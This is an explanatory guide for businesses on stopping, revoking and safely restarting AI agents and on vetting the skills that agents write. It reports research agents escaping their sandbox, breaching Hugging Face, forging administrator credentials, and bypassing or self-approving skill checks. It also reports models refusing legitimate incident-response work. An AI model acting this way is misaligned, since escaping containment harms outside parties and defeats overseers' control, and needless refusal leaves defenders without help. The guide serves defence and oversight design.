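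The rule also relies on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody did. By November, it had automated its response to one kind of event. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them to respond.

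A second incident came about a month after OpenAI published the rule. On 20 September a research agent gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. If the alert was in the highest category, the responders missed their deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

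### Practising a stop

A drill needs an agent that does something harmless and easy to count. The shop could have a test agent send one cent every second between two of the shop's own accounts. Someone orders a stop at 14:00:00, and staff look up the last payment in the payment service's records. If it went through at 14:00:07, the disconnection took seven seconds. The agent's own log is poor evidence because it may stop recording before the payments stop.

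Staff should write down six times: when the fault began, when the alarm sounded, when a person started checking, when that person decided, when the gateway first refused a payment, and when the last payment landed. Recording these separately shows what needs fixing. In September, nearly all the delay at OpenAI came after a person had started checking, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

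OpenAI now has a central stop for research work, called Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It runs on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. For the most capable research models, Control Room also fails closed. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly save and reuse the result of each permission check. With a system like this, one drill may take five seconds and the next 30, so the owner should repeat the drill and plan around the slowest result.

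Staff need to practise the procedure, just as the equipment needs testing. One drill could take place at night with the named person unavailable, and another with the gateway out of order. The deputy should try the procedure from a phone on mobile data, call the payment service's emergency number and find out whether anyone there can hold queued payments. Staff also need to practise issuing refunds by hand and putting the agent back into service.

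The drill should also cover the tools used to investigate the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the July attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The team then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Asking a model to analyse records from a simulated attack might reveal such refusals while there is still time to arrange access to a second model.

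Several results would show that the switch is likely to fail in a real incident:

- The console lists the agent as blocked, but payments keep appearing in the payment service's records.
- The test agent comes back without anyone restarting it.
- Responders can log in only through the machine or account that the agent controls.
- Nobody can match a payment to a particular agent.
- Only one employee knows how to complete the procedure.

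A successful drill is evidence only about the system as it was that day. The owner should repeat it after any change to the gateway, the logins or the hosting, and whenever the agent gets a new tool that can spend money. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape from its research environment. This tests whether the barriers hold, but a company still needs to test how its staff respond when one fails.

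### Whether a kill switch comes too late

Agents work so quickly that a kill switch may come too late to contain an incident. In the July break-in, for example, the agents had finished with Hugging Face six days before OpenAI's responders stopped the first tests.

Most of that delay came before anyone tried to use a switch, though. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and chose not to stop the test. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may work less well on one that looks different. A page also helps only if the person who answers it decides to stop the agent.

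A late stop can still be worth making. In the refund example, a stop after 12 minutes comes too late to save $9,600, but it would prevent the loss of another $48,000 over the next hour. The owner can also allow more time for a stop by delaying the effects of the agent's actions. If the gateway held every refund for 15 minutes before releasing it, a person who decided within 12 minutes of the alarm could cancel all 240. Every customer would wait an extra 15 minutes, which seems minor when a payment may take days to arrive.

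Disconnecting an agent can't undo actions that do all their harm at once. If an agent publishes a shop's customer list, disconnecting it a second later doesn't make the list private again. A kill switch is the wrong safeguard for such actions, which need a person's approval beforehand. When harm builds up over minutes or days, a switch can prevent much of it, provided that somebody notices the harm and is willing to use the switch.

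### Conditions for reconnecting

The owner can lift the block and release the held refunds after a false alarm, but after a real fault they should first be able to explain what went wrong. OpenAI couldn't do this when it ended its two-day pause in early July, because the leaders handling the crash didn't understand the full extent of what the agents had been doing. Another internal team had seen some of it in late May. Before reconnecting an agent, the owner should therefore ask everyone who works with it whether they have noticed anything odd, even if it seemed unimportant at the time.

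The agent also needs a clean machine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July in which a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. The shop should rebuild the agent's machine from a copy made before the fault, remove any accounts and skills the agent added, and issue new keys. Restarting the old process with its old memory could bring the problem back.

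Next, the owner should repeat the conditions that caused the failure and see whether the repaired agent behaves differently. OpenAI did this with another model, which it had trained for long tasks and given to a limited group of employees, after pausing access because the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. The shop could replay the messages that led to the bad refunds, with the payment tool connected to a test account. It should then practise stopping the repaired agent, since the repair may have changed the route the stop depends on.

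Somebody should write all this down for the second person who has to approve the restart. For the shop, one page would be enough to cover the cause, the changes, the test results and what would trigger another stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a much more demanding standard at AI laboratories, which would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation.

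Restoring access in stages is safer. After July, OpenAI first brought back a limited and more secure way for research models to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and says it restarted the run under stricter safety and security requirements. The September incident happened about three weeks later, so even a careful restart needs close monitoring.

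The shop can reconnect the agent in stages, reversing the order of the disconnection. Staff reconnect the rebuilt machine to the network, install the new keys and turn the schedules back on while the gateway still blocks every change. They check the held refunds against the orders one by one and pay the legitimate ones by hand. Then they let the agent look up orders, and later issue refunds that a person approves individually. The agent can pay refunds without approval again only after it has handled a normal day's requests correctly.

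## Checking that delegated work has stopped too

In a drill with one test payment a second, a gap of ten seconds is good evidence that the payments have stopped. A real refund agent works irregularly and hands jobs to other programs, so ten minutes without a refund could mean that it has stopped or that its next refund is due at midnight. The owner needs evidence about whether the jobs the agent has already handed off have stopped.

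### Why cancelling, ending and revoking are not enough

Zhu and Wang give an example that fits the shop easily. The refund agent has reserved $900 at the payment service and queued a message telling a worker program on another machine to complete the refund. The owner then successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. Later, the worker still collects the message and turns the reservation into a payment.

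None of the three steps affected the message or the reservation. The worker runs on another machine and doesn't need the agent's token. It has its own credential, and the payment service already checked the agent's token when it made the reservation. In both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, a reply to a cancel request doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

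In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) produced late effects like this in widely used software. The method was to pause work that a service had already approved, withdraw the permission or delete the pending messages, wait for the service's usual sign of success, and then let the work continue.

- In Kubernetes, a new request failed once the permission was gone, but the paused request still stored its data in all 30 trials.
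- In NATS, which passes messages between programs, the counters for stored and pending messages read zero after the deletion. But NATS had already handed one message to the application, which still published its result in all 30 trials.
- In Kafka, which stores streams of records, a withdrawn permission still produced a new record in all 10 trials after Kafka had reported the withdrawal complete. Waiting until every server had applied the withdrawal did not close the gap, because a server could still write a record for a request it had approved earlier.

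All three systems worked as designed. The NATS counters, for example, were correct about NATS but didn't measure anything in the application. Santos-Grueiro forced the timing that produced the late effects, so the trials show that such effects can happen, but not how often they do.

### Finding what can carry authority onwards

An owner has to search in a different place for each thing that can keep the agent's authority alive.

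| Carrier | How it outlasts the agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Child process or child agent | Keeps running after its parent ends, perhaps on another machine | The host's process list, the hosting company's list of running machines, and gateway logs |
| Derived credential | The agent used one token to get another | The identity service's record of issued tokens, and each service's list of keys and open sessions |
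| Queued message | Waits for another program to collect it | The queue's console, including messages waiting for a retry |
| Timer | Starts a job at a set time | Schedules on the host and in the cloud account, and emails set to go out later |
| Callback | An outside service contacts the shop's software after some event, which starts new work | The callback or "webhook" settings at each service |
| Reservation | Holds money or stock that another program can claim | The payment service's uncompleted payments, and suppliers' open orders |

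Timers and callbacks need particular care because they create new jobs. If the courier's system contacts the shop whenever a claim changes, deleting the current job won't stop the next change from starting another.

The agent's own records may leave out a child agent or a key that it found for itself, so it is safer to search each service for everything the agent's identity has created. This requires a list of services, which is best made when the agent is set up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a registration record that includes the agent's owner, allowed tools, memory stores, data sources and right to create sub-agents. It also recommends a new approval whenever the agent gains a tool or delegates to a sub-agent, which would keep the list up to date.

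### Ending one permission everywhere

Zhu and Wang's protocol withdraws one permission and then collects evidence that nothing can still act on it. Suppose the refund agent works under version 7 of the shop's permission, and the owner orders a stop at 15:00:00.

1. **Retire the permission.** A central record marks version 7 as ended. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit under version 7.
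2. **Block new grants.** From that entry onwards, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under version 7, so the agent can't give it to a new child agent. Work that already has this authority can still act.
3. **Set a barrier at every service that can produce an effect.** Each service starts refusing version 7. The payment service might do so at 15:00:04 and the courier at 15:00:09.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own number, and somebody or something must have accepted it, refused it or let it expire under an enforced deadline.
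5. **Collect a signed statement from each service.** It covers the barrier, any remaining work, the messages sent and received, and anything the service could not determine.

A refund that the payment service accepts at 15:00:02 still goes through, even though the permission has ended, because the service's barrier isn't in place yet. The protocol allows this, but the service must later provide a receipt showing that it accepted that exact refund before its barrier. Each service determines this from the order of events in its own log, so clocks at different companies don't have to match to the second.

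The fourth step checks for messages still in transit. The shop's queue could report that it is empty just after sending a refund message, and the payment service could report that nothing has arrived just before the message does. Both reports would be true, but the refund would still be on its way. The protocol matches messages by their individual numbers because comparing totals would miss a case where one message was lost and another was duplicated.

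### Putting the barrier in the right place

A barrier has to act at the last point where the service can still prevent the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) explains that a revocation can arrive after the agent last checked its permission, so the service has to check again when it commits the action.

Santos-Grueiro tested three ways of doing this. The first is to tie the approval to an exact action, so that nothing else can use it. The second is to check the permission again just before the effect. The third, for work that has already passed the last check, is to wait for it to finish before declaring the permission closed. With a suitable repair, late effects fell from 30 in 30 trials to none in Kubernetes and NATS, and from 10 in 10 to none in Kafka, while the work that was supposed to finish still did.

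Waiting slows the system. In a small test installation, the full Kafka repair reduced the rate at which the system could handle records by 15% to 19%. That would probably be acceptable for a payment service, since few shops issue refunds at anywhere near that rate.

Chains of child agents need a check at every link. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that verifies the whole chain from the child back to the original grant and looks for a revocation at each step. It never relies on a saved result that the chain was valid. If the shop revokes only the refund agent's authority, the next request from that agent's child fails, even though nobody revoked the child's own token.

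### Stopped, not stopped and cannot tell

Zhu and Wang's checker combines the signed statements into one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ("quiescent") | Every service on the list has a barrier, every message has an outcome, and no work can still use the old permission | Rely on the result for that permission and those services |
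| Not stopped | There is a known example of remaining work, such as an open job or an unanswered message | Close that work, then check again |
| Cannot tell ("indeterminate") | There is no known remaining work, but evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Get the evidence, or cut the service off |

One job known to be open is enough for a verdict of "not stopped", even if evidence about other jobs is missing. For example, if the payment service reports an open refund and the courier doesn't reply, the owner already knows of one job to close.

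"Stopped" here means only that version 7 can't cause another effect at any service on the list. The machine may still be running, the customer's case may still be open, and someone may still need to recover the bad refunds.

If a check times out without establishing whether delegated work has stopped, it must report "cannot tell", not "stopped". Suppose the courier hasn't replied for an hour. It may have no work left from the shop's agent, or its system may accept a $25 settlement tomorrow morning. The owner sees the same silence in both cases, so a rule that treats an hour of silence as "stopped" will be wrong in the second. Zhu and Wang prove the general result that if a service can neither list all its remaining work nor enforce a barrier, no observer can recognise every genuine stop without sometimes declaring a false one.

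The owner can rely on an expiry time, though, if the service enforces it. If the courier refuses every settlement under the old permission after midnight, the owner can count on no more going through after that. Zhu and Wang accept an expiry time as evidence only when the clock is trustworthy and the rules allow for delays.

The drawback is that a service that never responds can prevent a "stopped" verdict indefinitely. The shop may still start a new agent, but it should know that the old one could produce another refund.

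### What seventeen test cases can show

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases. In the most informative cases, a separate worker program had already scheduled an effect when the stop began. The worker confirmed that it had received the cancellation, then attempted the effect anyway.

| What the test did after the worker had scheduled the effect | Runs | Late effects that got through |
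|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | 2 |
| Retired the permission but set no barrier | 1 | 1 |
| Retired the permission and set a barrier | 2 | 0 |
| Did the same, then restarted the central record | 1 | 0 |
| Did the same while another process held an out-of-date copy of the record | 1 | 0 |

The other cases included missing barriers, messages still in transit and attempts to reuse a certificate. All 17 produced the outcome Zhu and Wang had registered. A separately written checker gave the same result for all 17 and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide mistakes.

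The comparisons are good evidence that the barrier blocked the scheduled job, because the job was the same in each one and retiring the permission without a barrier did not block it. The suite also shows that the software can follow the design through a restart.

But the suite is far too small to show how reliable the protocol would be in use. Its "effects" were harmless entries in a local record, and the services were only names inside the test program. Zhu and Wang's mathematical proofs go further, but only under assumptions that an owner may find hard to meet, including a complete list of routes to an effect. Santos-Grueiro's repairs are better evidence that real services can enforce a barrier, though each covered one narrow route in one installation.

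### An order that arrives but is not enforced

A company with many gateways faces the same problem inside its own network. An order to revoke an agent's access might pass from the identity service to a relay, which then has to update several gateways. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this path into six stages: the issuer (1) records the order, (2) queues it and (3) gets an acknowledgement; (4) the relay stores it; (5) every gateway enforces it; and (6) no further effects occur.

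They built the system on 16 rented machines, with eight gateways and two relays that each served four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one relay and its gateways. That relay still acknowledged and stored the order, so the sender had good reason to record it as delivered. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 test calls took effect. These were all the calls sent through the four gateways that hadn't received the order. No calls took effect when delivery worked normally or after the researchers repaired the connection. A second set of machines gave identical results.

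The failure rate was almost exactly half because the experiment's fault cut off half the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen. The experiment does show that "delivered" and "stored" don't guarantee that every gateway has stopped letting the agent through.

The researchers also ran a live agent on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. When the gateways enforced the order, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the order was stored but not enforced, it made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The contrast is clear, but these counts shouldn't be taken as typical because the agent completed few of its tasks successfully.

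Even a confirmation from every gateway can be premature. In eight test scenarios, a rule that counted storage as completion gave seven false "complete" verdicts, and a rule that waited for all gateway receipts gave five. Only a monitor that also checked for effects throughout a fixed period gave none. That monitor still counts an effect that happened before a late receipt arrived.

For the shop, this means resending the stop order until every gateway on a full list has confirmed it, and checking the payment service's own records for new payments. A backup channel for undelivered orders may not help, because the sender has already marked this one as delivered.

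### Sparing work that another owner authorised

The shop and a bookshop next door each have their own agent, and both agents delegate to a shared agent that files claims with couriers. The claims agent delegates the paperwork to a forms agent, which another company runs. The shop now wants to withdraw its delegation without stopping the bookshop's claims.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which agents should lose their permission when a delegation is withdrawn. They are the agents that had a valid chain of delegation from some owner before the withdrawal and no longer have any. In symbols, if *R* is the set of agents with a valid chain before the withdrawal and *R′* is the set after it, the agents to cut are *R* − *R′*.

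When the shop withdraws, the claims agent and the forms agent each still have a chain of delegation from the bookshop, so both stay on the list and keep working. If the bookshop had never delegated to the claims agent, both would disappear from the list and have to stop.

Simpler rules get one of these cases wrong. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the bookshop's claims, while cutting off only the agents in the shop's own system could leave the forms agent running at the other company without anyone's permission.

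The researchers compared these rules on recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source of permission, their rule left the agent running every time, whereas cutting everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it every time. The rule limited to one company's agents missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these totals don't measure how common such mistakes are in business.

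When several delegations are withdrawn at once, checking each withdrawal separately can miss agents that should stop. Suppose the shop and the bookshop both withdraw their delegations to the claims agent. Each check removes only one delegation, so the claims agent still has permission from the other. Neither check would find an agent that needs to stop, although no permission remains. The software has to remove both delegations before making the second list. In simulated networks, combining separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups of withdrawals that the researchers tried.

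The rule assumes that either owner's permission is enough. If a job needs both owners to agree, it must stop as soon as one withdraws. The owners also need a history of who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves that many different histories can lead to the same current permissions but different results after a later revocation.

VERA determines which agents may continue, but it doesn't cover jobs they have already begun. Suppose a damaged parcel contained goods from both businesses, both owners authorised the same claim, and the agent filed it under the shop's permission. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the claim can continue after the shop withdraws only if the software reauthorises it under the bookshop's current permission. The switch must happen in a single step and must not change or enlarge the claim.

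The claim for the shop's broken kettle has to stop, because the bookshop never authorised it. Without this restriction, the shared agent could keep the shop's jobs running just because it still has permission to work for somebody else.

### When an outside service offers no way to check

Some services offer no list of pending work, no way to set a barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. The verdict on these services is still "cannot tell", but the owner can limit the damage.

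Sometimes the service has a suitable control that the agent's tool leaves out. GitHub, a site where developers share code, can refuse to merge a proposed change if the code has changed since its review. The MCP tool that Santos-Grueiro tested had no such option, and in a trial it merged the newer, unreviewed code. In a wider check of 20 operations, the tools made for agents fully preserved a chosen control in only 11. An owner should read the service's own documentation before concluding that a check is impossible, because the gateway may be able to use a control that the agent's tool lacks.

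Limits set in advance still apply when a revocation arrives late. South suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. A credential good for 20 refunds of up to $40 each puts at most $800 at risk, however long the revocation takes. The limit must count individual refunds, though, because a batch accepted as one operation could contain hundreds.

The shop can also keep jobs in its own queue until they are due. This gives it time to cancel them, much like holding refunds at the gateway.

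After a stop, the owner can ask the company in writing to cancel anything outstanding and to confirm that it has, though the shop still depends on the company having checked properly. Meanwhile, the owner can lower the balance the service can draw on, or ask the bank to block its payments. Staff should watch the account for at least as long as the service can delay a job. If nobody knows how long that is, the incident should stay open.

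### Revoking an agent and removing it for good

Revocation ends an agent's access but can leave its registration and its relationships with other companies in place. South warns that a compromised agent then remains a dormant threat, since someone could later reactivate it.

To remove an agent permanently, a company should first delete its identity at the central identity service. South recommends a delete command under SCIM, a standard that companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts. SCIM's extension to agents was still experimental in October 2025. The identity service would then notify other companies through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices, so that they could remove the agent from their access lists. Somebody also has to take over or close the agent's files and other resources.

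A company can receive a notice of removal without acting on it, just as it can with a revocation order. Tokens that agents create for one another without contacting the issuer are even harder to revoke. South considers revocation along such a chain largely unsolved, because there is no clear mechanism for sending the order to every later holder at once.

Revocation is also likely to happen much more often than removal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists triggers that have no equivalent when an employee leaves, such as a change to the model or prompt, or false information planted in the agent's memory. The shop might revoke and restore the same agent several times in a year.

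The owner shouldn't delete the agent's identity until staff have searched queues, schedules and payment records for leftover work. Staff search by the identity's name, so deleting it first could make that work harder to find. The name shouldn't be reused afterwards either, because an old job could then run under the permissions of a new agent with the same name.

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) deals with the evidence that a removal is complete. According to Zhu and Wang, it checks the evidence in each of four areas (authority, execution, commitments and operational state) against a standard declared beforehand. For the refund agent, the owner might have to show that no credential still works, no job is running, no refund or reservation is outstanding, and no schedule or setting can start the agent again. If the payment service can't confirm the state of its reservations, the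 owner can still delete the agent's accounts but should record the removal as incomplete.

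## Holding new tools and skills until they are approved

Deleting the refund agent's accounts doesn't delete the skills it wrote. If the shop keeps them in a library its agents share, the next agent to handle an unhappy customer may load the store-credit skill and start giving money away again. The owner can prevent this by quarantining each new skill until somebody has approved it.

### How agents write and keep skills

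An agent with a skill library begins a task by searching the library. Software compares the task with the description of each stored skill and adds the few closest matches to the model's input. The agent can follow one of these skills or write a new one, and any skill it saves may turn up in later searches.

The standard example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, Voyager wrote its skills as code, tried them in the game and kept the ones that worked. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Voyager to MetaGPT, in which several agents share a library; to SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs; and to commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

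Voyager could learn this way safely because the game soon showed whether a skill worked, and a bad skill hurt nobody. A shop has no such test, since saying that store credit works only means that customers stop complaining. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems for creating skills. Some run tests before saving a skill, some ask another model to judge it, and some don't check at all.

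OpenClaw writes skills for its users by default. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explains that after ten rounds of model output, a background run searches the conversation for a lesson worth keeping, such as a correction from the user or a method that worked after trial and error. The run makes at most one change to the skills, and usually none. Its instructions exclude secrets, personal facts and one-off tasks. A change takes effect immediately, but the user can undo it.

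### Why downloads are only half the problem

An owner can install a stranger's skill in the library, or the agent can save one it wrote itself. Owners already have reason to check strangers' skills. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 marketplace skills that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, about one in 630.

Skills the agent writes itself also need checking, because Wu and colleagues found that harmful code can persist in agent-written copies after the owner removes the original. They also prove that screening only outsiders' submissions cannot reduce this copying once a bad skill is in the library. A blocklist of every original's name flagged none of 275 copies because the agent had renamed them.

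An agent can save an unsafe rule even when nobody is attacking it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a test in which an agent set up a service that reported diagnostic data from a group of machines, and a general rule about reporting such data was added to its library. When a later user asked for an ordinary software-building routine, the agent loaded the rule and added a command that sent out the machine's environment settings, which often include passwords.

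A skill's instructions can also be harmful, even if it contains no code. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) measured how often agents obeyed commands hidden in outside content, before and after they built up skills from experience. It reports that the rate rose from 82.2% to 97.8% for an agent running on the model GPT-OSS-20B, and from 90% to 100% on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The rate barely changed on Qwen3.8-27B, which had already obeyed 99.4% of the time. Some of the skills the researchers looked for direct the agent to carry out instructions it finds, without asking the user, and a reviewer who read only the scripts would miss them.

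### A library with two stores

Wu and colleagues propose splitting the agent's skill library into two stores. New skills from the agent go into a quarantine store. The agent can search only the other store, where every skill carries a reviewer's digital signature, a code computed from the skill's contents with a private key. Software can check a signature with the matching public key but can't produce one without the private key.

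Here is how the store-credit skill would pass through such a system.

**Submission.** The agent sends the instructions and any scripts or templates to the quarantine store as one package. It may send a revised version later, but it can't alter the one under review. An early OpenClaw design kept drafts under the file name PROPOSAL.md, and the software loaded only files named SKILL.md. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* describes "apply" as the only step that could change a live skill.

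**Record of origin.** The store attaches a record of where the skill came from.

| Entry | Store-credit skill |
|---|---|
| Author | Refund agent 7, with its model version |
| Task | A complaint about order 1187, Wednesday at 14:10 |
| What the agent had read | The customer's message, the damaged-goods skill and a page from the gift-card service |
| Contents | One page of instructions and one script |
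| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the files, which changes if they do |
| Earlier version | None |

The third entry is the most useful in an emergency. If the damaged-goods skill turns out to be malicious, the shop can look up every skill whose author had read it. The agent shouldn't fill in this record itself, because it could leave something out. The library's search log and the gateway's log can supply most of it.

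A skill's origins can also help the reviewer decide whether to approve it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, PoisonedEvolution, in which a simple rule rejected any skill whose supporting evidence all came from one group of related sources. The rule blocked all 25 poisoned skills of that kind. But the experiment assumed that related sources had already been identified, and attackers working together could imitate independent sources.

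**Requested permissions.** The package lists the tools it needs. Badhe and colleagues state the rule as *T*ₛ ⊆ *T*ₚ, meaning that every tool on the skill's list must be one the agent may already use in that situation. The store-credit skill fails because the refund agent isn't permitted to use the gift-card service. Even if a skill passes, a script could call a service that its list omits, so the gateway still has to refuse such calls when the skill runs.

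Chen and colleagues recommend deciding whether a skill is eligible before considering how useful it is. The reviewer first checks its origin, permissions, privacy, spending limits and whether the shop could reverse it. Only skills that pass are compared on usefulness. If usefulness came first, a reviewer who had just read that store credit halved complaints might overlook the unauthorised key. The reviewer also needs to see failures, because a skill drawn only from satisfied customers omits the cases in which a person refused a refund, and those cases show when the skill should not apply. Scanners and trial runs provide evidence for the review.

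The reviewer signs the exact version they examined. In Wu and colleagues' design, the signature covers the skill's name, description, contents, other recorded details and registration time. It includes the description because the search uses it to choose skills. If someone changed a description from "for damaged kettles" to "for all complaints", the agent would load the skill far more often, even though its contents were the same. In September 2026, OpenClaw similarly began storing each evaluation with one revision of a draft, and required a new evaluation if the live skill had changed since.

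To activate a signed skill, the system moves it into the searchable store and adds it to an approval log that only the reviewer can add to. The search checks both the signature and the log before returning a skill. The log identifies the specific stored entry as well as its contents, so the search won't return an identical copy that the agent leaves in quarantine, even though the copy's signature is valid.

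### Who holds the signing key

The reviewer keeps the private key where the agent can't use it to approve its own work, as with the secret behind SoundGate's approvals. The search software needs only the public key, which is safe to keep anywhere the agent can't replace it.

A signing service that signs whatever it receives gives the agent the same power as holding the signing key. A company could keep the key in a separate service that asks a named person to approve each signature and requires the same proof of identity as a stop order. The owner of a one-person shop can keep the key on a phone or a second laptop that the agent doesn't use. Whoever approves the signature should see the actual files, not the agent's summary of them.

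### What the guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues prove that a harmful skill written by the agent has a negligible chance of appearing in any later search, whichever model the agent uses. The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The search returns only entries that have a valid signature and appear in the approval log.
- The agent can't obtain the key, add to the log or get the reviewer to sign its skills.
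- Skills written by the agent stay in quarantine for the whole period that the proof covers.
- Searching the library is the only way for a stored skill to reach the model.

The third assumption greatly limits what the proof means in practice. It requires that nobody ever approve the agent's work in the library, but the shop wants to approve the good skills. Once approvals begin, the protection depends on the reviewer's error rate, which Wu and colleagues do not analyze. A reviewer who misses one harmful skill in twenty, and receives forty harmful skills over a few years, will approve about two of them.

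The fourth requirement, keeping quarantined text away from the model, is easy to break by accident. An error message might quote a quarantined skill, or a summary of an earlier conversation might include its steps, and the model would then read them. An agent that can run commands might also open the quarantine folder and read the file. The quarantine store therefore needs its own account or machine, where the agent can submit files but not read them.

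Chen and colleagues add that the design prevents copies from returning through a search but doesn't repair existing ones. A malicious skill that a reviewer has signed can also still do harm, although the agent's copies of it would no longer spread. An organization that adopts the system after a year of using an open library should therefore start by moving every unsigned skill into quarantine.

Quarantine also comes too late for the task in which the agent writes the code, because the agent may run the code before saving it. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that acted when the agent saved code. The filter kept every harmful copy it targeted out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks the code had already run and reached the researchers' test server. The gateway and sandbox have to contain that first run.

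### How holding areas fail

#### A command that skips the check

Skill Sandbox is an add-on for OpenClaw that places newly installed skills in a holding folder and scans them. Its "promote" command moves a skill into the live folder. An automated audit published on ClawHub's *Skill Sandbox* page found that the command doesn't scan the skill or check that an earlier scan found it clean. An agent that can run commands could use this command to approve its own work.

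According to its help text, the command skips the scan, but an owner who has read only the general description would expect the tool to require one. The same page lists clean ratings for the add-on from all 65 antivirus services, which were looking for malicious code, whereas this was an ordinary program with a badly designed command. The owner can find such a fault by trying to promote a harmless, unscanned skill from the holding folder.

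#### A live folder that the agent can write to

An agent that can save files in the live folder can bypass the promote command. ClawDocs' October guide *Skill Workshop* explains that in one OpenClaw release, the background run edited live skills with ordinary file tools, without creating a draft or saving the earlier version. The run's file tools worked only within the skills folder, but that restriction did not apply to its shell.

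Some agent software asks for approval before writing to sensitive places. Anthropic describes "protected paths" in Claude Code, where writes need approval unless the session lets the user bypass permission checks. An owner who relies on this should check that the skills folder is protected and test it by trying to write to it, since configuration folders may contain exceptions. Making the folder read-only for the agent's account is better, provided the agent can't change the account's permissions. The signature check is a second barrier, because a file the agent adds to the folder won't have a valid signature.

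#### Defaults that change

OpenClaw's own holding area weakened within months. OpenClaw introduced the feature in June 2026 with the warning "A skill is not just Markdown [a simple text format]. It changes future behavior." Its *Skill Workshop* announcement promised a review step before each change. The settings then left background learning off and required a person to approve a draft before the agent could apply it.

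By version 2026.10.4, both defaults had changed, so the background run could edit live skills directly and the agent could apply its own drafts. According to ClawDocs, an owner who wanted to review everything had to change two settings. Changing only the setting for background edits still let the agent approve its own drafts, while changing only the approval setting still let the background run edit skills without creating a draft.

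According to OpenClaw's current *Skill Workshop* page, review drafts are available again as an option, but changes still apply immediately unless the owner selects it. Even with drafts turned on, they cover only what the background run learns. The agent can still save a live skill when a user asks for one, so someone who successfully imitates the owner could request one too.

OpenClaw now saves the earlier version before every change. This helps with a badly worded checklist, since the owner can restore the old one in seconds, but it doesn't recover store credit that customers have already spent.

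#### Reviewers who approve everything

Suppose each of the shop's twelve refund agents proposes three skills a day, and a careful review takes ten minutes. The reviewer would need 12 × 3 × 10 = 360 minutes, or six hours, a day. A reviewer with only one hour has 100 seconds for each skill and will probably approve most of them.

Handing the review back to the agent doesn't solve this. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that writes a skill, checks it, repairs any fault and registers it. That can catch a broken script, but an agent that sees nothing wrong with an unauthorised gift-card key when writing the skill may see nothing wrong when checking it. OpenClaw has a chat command that makes the agent read all the waiting drafts and recommend which to keep. The agent asks the owner before saving any, but a hurried owner may just accept the recommendations of the same agent that wrote the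 drafts.

A second model is more independent, and it costs less than a human reviewer. Claude Code now uses one by default to review actions in interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that this "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it to replace review of sensitive operations. A shop could let a second model reject poor proposals and sort the rest, while a person decides on anything involving money.

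The shop can also limit each agent to one proposal a day and merge duplicates before review. A manager can occasionally insert a harmless skill with an obvious fault, such as a request for a payment tool it doesn't need, to check whether reviewers are still reading. If the reviewer approves it, the manager has found the lapse without harming customers.

### What the delay costs

Holding a useful skill for approval delays the time it would save. If the damaged-goods skill saves staff three minutes on each of 20 cases a day, a two-day wait loses 3 × 20 × 2 = 120 minutes of staff time. The loss is greater when the queue is full. OpenClaw allows 50 waiting drafts per agent, and once that limit is reached, its background reviews save no new drafts until the owner clears some.

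Many of the skills agents write aren't useful. *SoK* cites the benchmark SkillsBench, in which self-written skills lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with having no skills, and only one of five configurations improved. On those figures, an owner loses nothing by delaying an average unchecked skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds that libraries that check new skills more strictly before adding them usually outperform those that accept any proposed skill.

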